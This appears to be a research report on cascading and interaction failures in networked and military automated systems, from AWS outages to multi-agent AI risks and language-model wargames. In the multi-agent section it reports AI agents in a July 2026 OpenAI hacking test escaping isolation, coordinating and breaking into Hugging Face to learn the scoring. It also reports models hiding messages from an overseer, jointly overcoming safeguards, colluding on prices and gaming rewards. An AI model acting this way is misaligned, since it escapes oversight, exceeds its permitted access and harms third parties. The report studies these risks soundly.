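Computer networks have failed in a similar way. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power, and its DynamoDB database spreads each customer's tables over many storage servers. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts*, the database failed in the eastern United States in September 2015. Storage servers had to request a list of the parts of the tables they held from a central service. Customers' use of a new feature had added to the load, and servers that received no response within the allotted time took themselves offline (Fortune, 2015). Taking one such server offline protects the data, but so many went offline that customers lost access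 to the database. The servers' repeated requests kept the central service too busy to recover, and AWS had to pause the requests before it could add capacity.

### How one failure sets off the next

In a threshold model of a cascade, each unit fails once enough others have failed. Suppose each of ten patrol boats is programmed to idle and stop transmitting if it loses contact with too many of the others, because silence may mean that the network is down. Their makers chose different limits, so boat 2 idles when one other boat goes silent, boat 3 when two do, and so on up to boat 10, which idles when all nine others are silent. If a fault silences boat 1, boat 2 idles, then boat 3, and so on until all ten are silent.

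If the maker of boat 2 raises its limit from one silent boat to two, no other boat reaches its limit when boat 1 stops, and the remaining nine carry on. The average limit barely changes, from 5 to 5.1, so a planner who knew only the average could not tell whether the fault would stop one boat or all ten.

Overload can create failure thresholds that nobody programmed. For example, ten relay drones might each carry 80 messages a second, with a limit of 95. If one fails, the other nine share its load and carry about 89 each, which is within their limit. If two fail, the remaining eight would need to carry 100 each, so all eight fail.

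### Two networks that depend on each other

Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, studied cascades that pass back and forth between two networks. Their example was a power network and the computer network that controls it and runs on its electricity. In the model, each unit depends on one unit in the other network. It works only if that partner works and it is still connected to the main group of working units in its own network.

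In a small example of this process, a base has six radio relays and six generators, each numbered 1 to 6. Each relay needs power from the generator with the same number, and that generator receives its commands through the relay. The relays are linked in a chain in the order 1–2–3–4–5–6, and cables link the generators in a chain in the order 6–3–5–1–4–2.

Relay 2 fails. This cuts off relay 1, which reached the others only through relay 2, but relays 3 to 6 still work. Generators 1 and 2 lose their relays and stop, which cuts off generator 4, since it sat between them on the cable. Relay 4 then loses power, which separates relay 3 from relays 5 and 6. Relay 3 drops out because it is the smaller group, and generator 3 stops. Generator 3 was the only connection between generators 5 and 6, so no connected group is left.

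If neither network had depended on the other, losing relay 2 would have left four relays working, and losing generator 2 would have left five generators working. An engineer who tested each network separately would have found both fairly robust.

For very large networks with random links, Buldyrev and colleagues calculated the point of collapse exactly. If each unit has *a* links on average within its own network, a working group survives only if the initial failure spares more than 2.4554/*a* of the units. For a single network the corresponding share is 1/*a*. With four links per unit, a network on its own can lose 75 per cent of its units before it falls apart, but two interdependent networks can lose only about 39 per cent. Their equations give these results on the way there:

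| Units lost at the start | Still working, one network alone | Still working, two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |

A single network degrades gradually, while damage to a pair of interdependent networks looks tolerable until one more small loss makes the pair collapse. The review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) describes the same contrast between continuous and abrupt breakdown. A commander who had seen a force still work after losing a third of its units would have little reason to expect the collapse.

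More links within each network help the pair survive greater losses. With eight links per unit instead of four, it survives the loss of up to 69 per cent. This is consistent with May's condition, under which more links make a system less stable, because May's links transmit disturbances and these provide alternative routes to the main group. Real links between machines often do both.

Well-connected hubs make a single network more resistant to random failures. But they make a pair of interdependent networks more fragile than a pair with the same average number of links spread more evenly, because a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected unit in the other. For example, a command post linked to every other unit may draw its power from one generator at the end of a cable.

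The model is more fragile than most real networks because it assumes that no unit has a battery, a backup partner or a way to run for an hour without orders. A later overview with the same title, *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), also covers networks that only partly depend on each other. Another limitation is that the threshold is sharp only in very large networks. In a force of a hundred units, chance would decide the outcome when losses fell within a range of several percentage points. The model therefore doesn't give a safe level of losses for any actual force, but it is a good reason to test networks together if they depend on each other.

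### The AWS outage of October 2025

AWS suffered a much larger failure on the night of 19 October 2025, and this one combined an interaction effect with a cascade. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* is a detailed account by the company responsible, but it gives specific times and openly describes the company's mistakes.

Other programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the system that translates a name into network addresses. One AWS program, the Planner, regularly wrote a new plan listing the addresses to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, applied the plans. AWS ran the copies independently in separate locations so that if one failed, the others could continue.

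Before an Enactor began work, it checked that its plan was newer than the one in force. That night one Enactor passed this check and then met unusual delays. Meanwhile the Planner wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them. The slow Enactor, relying on its outdated check, then reached DynamoDB's main entry in Northern Virginia and overwrote the new plan with its old one. The second Enactor had just started deleting very old plans, and it deleted the one the slow Enactor had applied, along with every address for the service. No Enactor could repair the resulting state, so people had to restore the addresses by hand.

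The Enactors shared a design flaw, but the failure appeared only when two copies ran at once at very different speeds. Checking a plan's age and deleting old plans are each sensible. AWS added redundancy to guard against the loss of one copy, but this also made the race possible, because a single Enactor cannot overtake itself. Two command posts that both update a force's list of interceptor assignments could fail in the same way. *AWS re:Invent 2025*, an unofficial transcript of a talk by an AWS engineer, describes three Enactors in the race instead of two, which would not change the mechanism.

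The addresses were back by 2:25 a.m. Pacific time, after a little over two and a half hours. The whole disruption lasted more than fourteen hours because other services had failed in the meantime. AWS's EC2 service, which rents out virtual servers, uses a manager program that must check in with every physical machine every few minutes. These check-ins depended on DynamoDB, so the manager's connections to the machines gradually expired. Customers' existing servers kept running normally, but EC2 could not start new ones on a machine without a connection.

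When DynamoDB returned, the manager tried to reconnect to all the machines at once. There were so many that attempts timed out before it could finish them, and it queued them again. Suppose a control station can reconnect 20 drones a minute, and each drone gives up after five minutes and sends a new request. If 300 drones send requests at once, the station reconnects 100 in the first five minutes. From then on, every request that reaches the front of the queue has already expired, so the station stays busy but reconnects nobody. AWS engineers got their system out of this state by limiting new work and restarting the managers, which emptied the queues.

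The next delay was in sending network settings to new servers. AWS's load balancers, which divide traffic among servers, began to use some of them before the settings arrived. Sound equipment failed automatic health checks, so the system removed it from service, then restored it when it passed the next check. This switching increased the load on the health checks, which slowed down and triggered further removals. Engineers ended this at 9:36 a.m. by turning off the automatic removals. As with the idling boats, a rule that is safe for one unit was applied to many at once.

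AWS planned to limit how much capacity one load balancer could remove in such an event. That rule suits servers better than boats, because a server that fails a health check may still be working, and keeping it in service usually does little harm. When a boat has rejected its orders, there may be a good reason for it to stop, and forcing some boats to continue could be more dangerous than letting them all idle.

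### Mixed fleets and uniform fleets

One answer to shared faults is to buy several types of boat. Suppose each type has a one in 1,000 chance per mission of a fault that stops every boat of that type, and a fleet divides its boats equally among the types. The table's second and fourth columns apply if the types fail independently. The third applies if a tenth of these faults stop all types together, as jamming might.

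| Types of boat | All boats stop, types independent | All boats stop, a tenth of faults shared | At least one type stops | Kinds of meeting to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 250 | 10 |

A second type makes total loss much rarer but doubles the chance of losing half the fleet, which is worthwhile only if half the boats can finish the mission. If some faults reach every type, as the language-model evidence suggests, nearly all the protection comes from the second type. A third and fourth mainly add pairings of unlike boats whose rules could conflict. Four types have six such pairings. If each pairing clashed in one mission in 1,000, about 0.6 per cent of missions would include a clash, although a clash might mean losing two boats, whereas a shared fault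 means losing the fleet.

Uniform fleets also have interaction effects. The Enactors were copies of one program, and so were the 600 drones that crowded onto one radio channel and then the other. But a uniform fleet has only one kind of interaction to test, and engineers can fix a problem everywhere with one update, although that update could also give every boat a new fault.

The number of manufacturers is a poor measure of how varied a fleet is. The GARC boats in the June 2025 test ran two companies' software, so a fault in one program would not necessarily have stopped them all, but they shared a hull and an engine. Elsewhere, different hardware runs the same software. Garfinkle (2026), in *Inside Anduril*, reports that Lattice is set to become the backbone of nearly every major American counter-drone programme, and that it can combine data from other vendors' sensors. L3Harris says that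 its software has controlled machines from different manufacturers, according to Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026). Shared software makes it easier for machines from different makers to work together, but a fault in it can affect them all at once.

Tieman and Markou borrow a distinction from ecology between functional diversity and response diversity. A system has functional diversity when its parts do different jobs, and response diversity when parts with the same job react differently to the same disturbance. Response diversity is the kind that protects against a shared fault. Ten boats with different hulls have little response diversity if they all rely on one navigation signal. Two boats of the same model have more if one navigates by satellite and the other by comparing its camera picture with a chart.

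The trade-off is therefore less severe than a choice between one type of machine and many. A force can vary the sensors, navigation and classifiers inside its machines, so that they are less likely to make the same errors, and standardise the rules by which they treat one another, such as who gives way. But a common rule is still a shared component. If every maker adopted the rule that a boat idles when it rejects an order, one badly formed message could stop boats from every maker.

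## What experiments and incidents with groups of AI agents show

Armed forces publish little about how their automated systems behave together, but researchers have begun to study groups of AI agents openly. An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over several steps with little supervision. Most recent agents run on language models, so unlike a track classifier or an interceptor, they can discuss a problem in ordinary sentences and improvise. Some failures in groups of agents depend on those abilities, while others could occur just as easily between two simple machines.

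### Failure modes and risk factors

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures by the agents' goals and whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with partly different goals reach a result that could be better for some without being worse for the others. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, such as two sellers keeping prices high.

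By this definition, machines on the same side can be in conflict. Agents share a goal only if they rank every outcome identically. Two radios that raise their power to overcome each other's interference rank outcomes differently, because each has its own link to maintain. Both end up at maximum power with signals no clearer than before, so both would do better if they both used less power.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another, but they warn that conflict and collusion could get worse. Narrow systems will not automatically improve in the same way, because advances in language models' ability to negotiate do not give a boat's steering program that ability.

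The same work lists seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. The right-hand column gives an invented example of each in a networked force.

| Risk factor | Meaning | Military example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others do not | A ship receives a label without the classifier's score |
| Network effects | A small change in the agents or their links greatly changes the group | The loss of one relay cuts off half the drones |
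| Selection pressures | Training and buying decisions favour bad behaviour | A navy buys the boats that finish exercises fastest, which are the ones that rarely give way |
| Destabilising dynamics | Systems that adapt to one another create feedback loops | Drones crowd onto one radio channel, then the other |
| Commitment and trust | Agents that cannot make credible promises miss the gains from cooperation | Two allies' drones waste time on wide detours because neither can rely on the other to hold its course |
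| Emergent agency | Harmless parts acquire goals or abilities together | A mapping drone and a delivery drone can together find and strike a target |
| Multi-agent security | Groups give attackers new openings | An enemy captures one drone and uses its link to send false tracks to the rest |

Hammond and colleagues leave out risks that would arise in much the same way with a single system, so their subject is close to interaction effects. They focus on advanced agents, though they say many of the risks also apply to simpler systems. Their list draws on theory, past events and experiments, but does not show how often each failure happens.

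### Two driving conventions

Two drivers trying to let an ambulance through can block it if one pulls over to the left and the other to the right. Hammond and colleagues reproduced this with two copies of the language model GPT-3.5. They trained one on American rules for emergency vehicles, which require drivers to move right, and the other on Indian rules, which require them to move left. A stronger model, GPT-4, wrote the training examples, and people reviewed them. In 40 simulations, a vision model described the road to both drivers, and each then chose an action.

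The two trained models failed in 31 of the 40 simulations, while models without the special training failed in 2. With so few simulations, the true failure rates are uncertain (roughly 62 to 88 per cent and 1 to 17 per cent, respectively), but chance cannot plausibly explain the gap.

Each trained model had learned a rule that works well among drivers who share it, so a test with drivers from one country would have missed the problem. That makes this a clear interaction effect. But the researchers chose two rules they knew were incompatible. The experiment shows how badly such a pair can perform, but it doesn't measure how often separately built systems have incompatible rules.

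The untrained models probably coordinated well because they tended to act the same way, which complicates the case for buying varied machines. Similar training can lead two classifiers to make the same mistakes, but it can also help two oncoming drivers avoid a collision if it makes each swerve to the right. Variety therefore helps when machines check each other's judgement but hurts when they have to anticipate each other's movements.

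Communication would solve the drivers' problem. Agents with the same goal have no reason to lie to each other, so one can announce its choice and the others can follow. Narrow systems could do this with a two-value message, "left" or "right". But their designers would have to know in advance that the machines needed to agree on a side, and Hammond and colleagues point out that this may not be obvious in unfamiliar situations. An agent that uses language might notice the problem and ask, but a boat could not if its message format had no field for the choice of side.

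Hammond and colleagues expect failures to persist even among agents that can communicate, when decisions take a fraction of a second or communication takes too many resources. In war, jamming also makes communication difficult.

### When agents share a limited supply

Language models also do poorly when they share a resource that can run out. In a 2024 study that Hammond and colleagues describe, Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models in three simulations where agents fished a lake, grazed animals on common land or ran factories that polluted. Each agent could gain by taking more, but together they could destroy the resource. Even the best models preserved it in only 54 per cent of cases.

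Earlier experiments with simpler learning programs suggest a mechanism. When one agent began to take too much, the others often took more too. Suppose five boats fish a lake that holds 100 tonnes of fish, and the fish left at the end of each month double, up to that limit. If each boat takes 10 tonnes a month, 50 tonnes remain and the lake refills.

Then one boat takes 20 tonnes, leaving 40, which grow back to only 80. If all five boats try to take 20 tonnes in the second month, they empty the lake. If the other four keep to 10 while the first still takes 20, the lake runs out in the third month. To hold the stock at 80, the four would have to cut their catch to 5 tonnes each. A single faulty member can therefore ruin a group in which everyone else follows a sensible rule, unless the others compensate.

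Friendly machines can compete for radio capacity, charging points or interceptors. Hammond and colleagues give the civilian example of an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. Battle-management programs could similarly reserve more interceptors than they need. Suppose three programs share ten interceptors, and each tries to reserve four in case its own sector is attacked. The third program gets only two, even before any attack begins. If the attack then comes in the third program's sector, the other eight interceptors stay on the ground while drones get through.

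A rule that reserves early and releases late can cause this failure without any greed or reasoning. It would be easier to prevent than overuse by language models, since an engineer can cap each program's reservations. The 54 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to how often narrow systems would exhaust a shared supply.

### Pricing software at German petrol stations

The best field evidence on learning programs concerns cooperation at customers' expense. In 2017, many German petrol stations began using software that adjusts prices in response to past prices, competitors and the weather. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2020 working paper by Assad and colleagues, which found that the software raised margins over wholesale prices by 9 per cent at stations with local competitors, and by 28 per cent in markets with exactly two stations when both used it.

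Margins in these markets did not rise when only one of the two stations adopted the software. If the software had raised margins merely by predicting demand better, it should also have helped a station that adopted it alone. Margins rose only when two programs could react to each other, so the increase was probably an interaction effect, even though nothing had malfunctioned.

Fast reactions can keep prices high without any agreement. Suppose two stations each serve 100 customers an hour at a margin of €4 per customer, earning €400 an hour. If one station cuts its margin to €3.50 and attracts 150 customers an hour, it earns €525 an hour until the other responds. The cut is profitable if the response takes a day. But if the other station's program matches the cut within five minutes, the first station soon has 100 customers an hour again at the lower margin, and earns only about €365 in the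 first hour. A program that learns from its own profits would stop cutting prices, even without instructions to cooperate or any communication with its rival.

This is one possible explanation, and the margins alone do not show what the programs learned. Assad and colleagues also had no list of the stations that used the software, so they inferred which ones did from sudden changes in how stations set prices. Hammond and colleagues say the results strongly suggest the programs adapted in order to collude. The evidence for weaker competition is better than the evidence for that explanation.

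Other studies make collusion among programs more plausible. Calvano and colleagues in 2020 and Klein in 2021 showed that simple programs can learn to collude in simulated markets. In 2021, Wieting and Sapi reported collusion on the largest online marketplace in Belgium and the Netherlands, where sellers use programs to compete for the most prominent place on a product's page.

Collusion of this kind is hard to notice. The two pricing programs on Amazon drew attention because they raised the price of a textbook to millions of dollars. If a petrol station's margin is 8 cents a litre, an increase of 28 per cent adds only about 2 cents, which drivers would probably not find strange. An interaction effect in a military force could be just as hard to notice if, for example, a fleet always worked but used a fifth more fuel than it should.

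Unwanted cooperation could also affect military training. For example, a learning attacker and a learning defender might practise against each other in a simulator. The attacker gains points for drones that return safely as well as for hits, and the defender loses points for every interceptor it launches. Both could then improve their scores without learning to fight if the attacker's drones turned back early and the defender held fire. Freezing the software before deployment would stop it from learning new arrangements like this, but would preserve any it had learned in the simulator.

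### Hidden messages and abilities that only groups have

Language models can hide messages from an overseer. In a 2024 experiment by Motwani and colleagues, one model had to hide a secret message in innocent-looking text so that a second model could read it but an equally capable overseer would not notice. GPT-4 succeeded 26 per cent of the time, GPT-3.5 18 per cent and Mixtral 8x7B 16 per cent, all without being trained for the task. GPT-2 could not do it. The best models are now well ahead of all of these, so the figures are a poor guide to what current models could do.

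Fixed messages leave much less room for hidden information. A field with ten possible labels carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, while free text between language models can carry thousands of times as much. Ordinary training also doesn't reward a classifier for hiding information in that field.

But a program can mislead others without language. In 2023, Shearer and colleagues trained a narrow trading program only to maximise profit, and it learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, which misled others about market conditions. A learning drone might find a similar trick. For example, if other drones give way to any drone that reports a low battery, a drone rewarded for fast deliveries could learn to run its battery down.

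Groups can also do things that none of their members can do alone. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jones and colleagues on how several individually safe models can together overcome their safeguards. As with the two driving conventions, testing each model separately would reveal nothing wrong.

Some group effects are useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in 2019 that "silly rules", which have no direct effect on anyone's reward, can help a group adapt and cope with uncertainty because they give members more information about one another. For example, a fleet might require every boat to send a short signal on the hour. The signal does nothing for the mission, and the rule would not help a boat operating alone. But when a boat in the fleet misses a signal, the others can tell that it may not be following the other rules either, and can keep clear of it before a collision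 is likely.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a much larger group of AI agents acted together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI test of hacking ability. In August, OpenAI published its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). According to METR, the test was meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the main motive seemed to be finding out how the test was scored, not stealing the answers.

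The failure of isolation also undermines the usual statistics of testing. A tester who saw no attacks from 1,200 independent agents could conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than one agent in 400 would attack. If the agents can influence one another, the 1,200 may amount to little more than one observation of a group, and the absence of attacks would be very weak evidence about the next group.

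These numbers do not show how many agents would have attacked without contact with each other. Similar agents with the same task might make the same choice separately, just as copies of one classifier make the same mistake. To separate the effect of communication from that of similarity, researchers would need to compare this group with one that really was isolated. Still, given how much the agents communicated, it is unlikely that 700 of them reached the same decision independently.

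Narrow systems could not have organised themselves in this way. A drone that can transmit only its position and status cannot propose a plan or recruit others. But systems that their designers believe to be separate can still affect one another by accident. For example, two radars without a data link may receive each other's pulses. A network diagram shows only intended links, so testers can check for accidental effects by switching one system on and off and measuring whether the other behaves differently.

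### What experts think

A survey of 272 experts from 37 countries gives some idea of how seriously specialists take such risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports their views on 24 kinds of AI risk, collected in three rounds from September to November 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer the same questions in each round, see one another's anonymous reasons between rounds, and may change their answers. Multi-agent risk, in which 109 participants claimed expertise, was one of the 24. The survey defined it broadly enough to include conflict, collusion, cascading failures and new security weaknesses.

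The answers are expert opinions rather than measurements. The experts did not place multi-agent risk among the five most severe, which were dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers or states, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. But they gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even if governments and companies took practical and affordable precautions. The survey's examples of a catastrophe included more than a million deaths and more than $100 billion in losses.

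One participant called multi-agent systems "more a catalyst of other risks" than a separate risk. If that is right, the ranking understates their importance, because a cyberattack by a group of agents could fall under cyberattacks rather than multi-agent systems. Another participant feared that people would lose track of millions of interacting agents while depending on them too much to switch them off.

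These probabilities may be too high. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the participants are specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accuracy, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than the best forecasters do. People who volunteer for such a survey may also worry more about AI risk than their colleagues do.

The survey's scale also fits most military accidents poorly. The deaths of the Tornado's two crew members in 2003 would count as "substantial", the middle of five levels, as would any accident that killed up to 99 people. A force could suffer frequent friendly-fire accidents between its own machines without coming near the survey's threshold for catastrophe.

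Scenarios are another way to look for risks before there is much data. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) imagined an electricity grid in which AI agents trade power. They identified four possible patterns: herding, unspoken collusion on prices, chaotic markets, and agents developing their own communication. Their definition of an agent includes programs as simple as a heating controller, so the method could also suit a network of narrow systems. But a scenario shows only what might happen, and the researchers describe work on these risks as just beginning.

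### How far the findings apply to narrow systems

Some failures of language-model agents come from the models themselves. Xing and Lin note that such agents may give different outputs when they repeat a task, interpret vague instructions too literally, or fill gaps with invented information. An early mistake can spoil the later steps of a long plan. A narrow system with fixed inputs avoids many of these failures. An order that assigns interceptor 4 to track 17 leaves little to interpret, although the track may be wrong.

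Narrow systems also have fewer ways to recover from miscoordination. Two language-model agents that disagree about a vehicle can compare observations and work out a plan that no designer anticipated, whereas the two munitions in Wallin's story could do only what their makers had programmed. Experiments with language-model agents might therefore underestimate miscoordination between narrow systems, especially in situations the designers did not foresee.

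The programs at the German petrol stations are probably the closest civilian match to a network of narrow systems that learn. Each did one job in the field, and different owners ran them without a shared plan. They are a weaker match for military software that does not change during a mission. The driving experiment used language models, but two programs of a few lines each would have the same clash between left and right. The hidden messages and the events at Hugging Face depended much more on general abilities, so they are weak evidence about radars, boats and interceptors.

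These figures would not carry over to a military network. The 31 failures in 40 simulations depended on the two rules the researchers chose, and the 28 per cent rise in margins depended on local competition for petrol. Researchers learned most when they could compare a mixed pair to a matched pair, or a market with one adopter to a market with two. Military testers could use the same method by running an exercise with one new system and then with two, keeping everything else as similar as possible.

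The division between general agents and narrow systems is also becoming less clear. Maven, the American targeting software, now includes a language model. Hammond and colleagues describe a Palantir promotional video that demonstrates a language model supporting decisions in battle. They also cite simulated crises in which language models played countries and tended to escalate.

A language model that gives orders to narrow systems could bring ambiguity back into a network of fixed messages. Suppose a commander types "cover the harbour", and the model has to turn this into settings for a patrol boat and an air-defence battery. It might set the boat to watch and report, and the battery to fire at anything that approaches. Both machines would carry out valid orders correctly, but the battery might fire on a friendly drone that the boat had called in for a closer look.

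## Escalation between the automated systems of opposing forces

Rival countries will not share their military software, so they cannot test their automated systems against each other in exercises, as one country can with two of its own air-defence programs. The rival systems' first full encounter may therefore come in a crisis, with live weapons. Some writers fear that automated forces could push each other into fighting before anyone can stop them, a scenario called a "flash war" by analogy with the stock-market "flash crash" of 2010.

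### The flash-war argument

Altmann and Sauer, a physicist and an international relations specialist who both want a ban on autonomous weapons, set out the argument in detail in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017). They begin by arguing that a drone that waits for an operator's command reacts later than one that decides for itself, so each side has a reason to let its machines decide. Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, said in 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal decisions only where events moved faster than people could react, as in cyber or electronic warfare. But he conceded that a less cautious competitor might force the United States to reconsider.

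In a crisis, the two sides might station swarms of such drones close together. Each side's software would have a fraction of a second to respond to signs of an attack, by evading or by shooting before its drones were destroyed. A glint of sunlight that resembles a rocket flame, a sudden manoeuvre or a malfunction could set off the first reaction. The other side's software would then detect a real manoeuvre or shot and respond. By the time people understood what was happening, the two sides might be fighting a battle and taking losses.

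Scharre argued in 2016 that the damage an autonomous system can do depends on how dangerous its task is and how much time passes before a person can correct it. He listed unintended escalation in a crisis among the possible results, alongside friendly fire and civilian deaths.

An example with invented numbers shows why each side might miss the risk of escalation in its own tests. Suppose rival swarms patrol opposite sides of a strait, and each side's software turns on targeting radars in response to the other's, within half a second. Each side tested its software against a stand-in for the enemy that turns on 0.8 radars for every one it detects. Its own software turns on 1.2, so the loop gain in the tests was 1.2 × 0.8, or 0.96, and every disturbance died out. But both real systems turn on 1.2, so the real gain is 1.44. If a glint of sunlight leads one side to turn on five radars, the other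 turns on six. After 17 reactions, which take 8.5 seconds, one side has more than 100 radars on. If the other side's software fires when it detects 100, the shooting starts too soon for an officer to intervene by phone.

Altmann and Sauer contrast escalation between automated systems with the false alarms of the Cold War. American and Soviet warning systems mistook sunlight on clouds, and in one case a training tape, for signs of a nuclear attack. Each time, people checked again and held back. They had time because missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours. No authority can stop the systems of two hostile states at once, the way a stock exchange can stop all its traders.

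CNAS (2021) reports that Chinese scholars write of a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans of "hyperwar", meaning combat too fast for people to control. It warns that this could make a war harder to limit and harder to end.

Altmann and Sauer say that the escalation spiral requires fast weapon systems on both sides, so it would not occur against an enemy without them. But they expect swarms to make deliberate surprise attacks more tempting, because swarms are cheap, risk no pilots and are hard to defend against. If swarms could threaten missile submarines or the antennas that carry nuclear orders, even a conventional clash could alarm a nuclear power.

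### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British scientist, modelled a slower kind of escalation in the first half of the twentieth century. In his model of an arms race, *x* and *y* are the military efforts of two states, for example their yearly spending:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The reaction terms *k* and *l* measure how strongly each state responds to the other's effort, and the restraint terms *a* and *b* measure how strongly the cost of its own effort holds it back. The constants *g* and *h* stand for grievances or ambitions that would lead a state to arm even if its rival had no weapons.

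The race settles only if *ab* is greater than *kl*. If *y* rises by 1 and stays there, the first state raises its effort until the extra cost balances the extra threat, which is a rise of *k*/*a*. The second state responds by adding *l*/*b* times that amount. Each trip round the loop therefore multiplies the change by *kl*/(*ab*), the loop gain, and the change dies out only if the loop gain is below one.

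Suppose *a* and *b* are 1, *k* and *l* are 0.5, and *g* and *h* are 10. The product of the restraint terms is 1 and the product of the reaction terms is 0.25, so the race is stable. If both states start with no weapons, their efforts rise quickly at first and then level off at 20. If *k* and *l* are 1.2 instead, the reaction product is 1.44 and the race is unstable. From the same start, both efforts pass 300 after ten years and reach about 2,700 after twenty.

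One restrained state can stabilise a race with a very reactive one. If *k* is 2 and *l* is 0.4, their product is 0.8 and the race settles, although at the high levels of 150 and 70. Similarly, either side in the strait could have prevented the spiral by reducing its own response from 1.2 radars to 0.8, but it would have had to know the other side's response rate to see that this was necessary.

Richardson's model is only a loose guide to machines. A defence budget reflects thousands of decisions and changes gradually, while software often responds in jumps. In the strait, a swarm holds fire when it detects 99 radars and opens fire at 100. Taxpayers may object to the cost of an arms race, but a launcher has no restraint term unless an engineer writes one, and without one it may stop only when it runs out of ammunition. Richardson's terms are also constant, whereas a software update can change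 a machine's reactions overnight.

### RAND's wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, explores how people might manage such machines. It draws on a wargame in which the players' forces included AI and autonomous systems. In the game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended.

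The players also changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to signal resolve. A threat is more believable if the side making it has given up some of its power to hold back, but this also leaves less time for anyone to correct a mistake. A commander who switches a swarm to automatic fire to deter an attack therefore makes an accidental attack more likely.

RAND concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding the signals that deterrence depends on, especially signals of de-escalation. In an article that discusses the wargame, the Sasakawa Peace Foundation notes that strategists will have to consider people deterring machines, machines deterring people, and machines deterring one another.

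RAND calls its report exploratory. The players' use of autonomy settings in the wargame is a plausible sign of what commanders might do. But no real automated systems fought each other in the game, and a wargame cannot show how often such systems would escalate.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have since put language models in charge of countries in simulated crises. These models are general rather than narrow systems, but the simulations let researchers observe automated opponents reacting to each other many times.

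*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes an influential early experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024). In each simulation, eight fictional nations, all played by the same language model, interacted for 14 simulated days. They chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. Rivera and colleagues tested five models in three starting situations and ran each simulation ten times. All five models escalated at first, in no predictable pattern. But according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and violent or nuclear actions were rare.

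Elbaum and Panter repeated the version with a neutral start, using a small model, Mistral-7B. Each action scored between −2 points for de-escalation and 60 for a nuclear attack. With the usual settings, the average score was 6.37. Making the model's choices less random cut the average by 48 per cent, and a short instruction to think about de-escalation cut it by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear attacks. Some escalation remained in every version.

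They conclude that calls to restrict such models are premature, but one small model and ten runs of each version are limited evidence for that. Because every nation received the same instruction, the experiment shows that restraint works when all sides adopt it, but not what happens when a restrained side faces an aggressive opponent.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) provides some evidence on escalation between opposing AI systems. Three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers based loosely on the Cold War rivals. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.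 The players moved at the same time, and their actions could differ from what they had announced.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent). In 76 per cent of the games, at least one side escalated to threatening a strategic nuclear attack. Full strategic nuclear war occurred three times, but a model deliberately chose it only once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, and a rule that simulated accidents raised it to full war.

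The rules probably encouraged these results. The side that chose the higher level of escalation gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game. This may be partly why no model chose any of the eight options that conceded something. Accidents, which occurred in 86 per cent of the games, could only raise the level of an action. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. The 95 per cent figure therefore describes how these models behaved under these rules, and is not an estimate of what would happen in a real crisis.

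The differences between pairs of players are more relevant to interaction effects. In a scenario about a threatened alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling, such as putting forces on alert. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini reached strategic nuclear threats in a 16-turn game. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline against the other two models, which took advantage of its restraint. In games with a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won six of eight. Testing it only against its own copy in the alliance scenario would have given a very misleading picture of its behaviour. However, Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from other differences between the scenarios.

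The opponent de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks. Crossing a nuclear threshold typically led the opponent to escalate in turn, which resembles a high-gain feedback loop.

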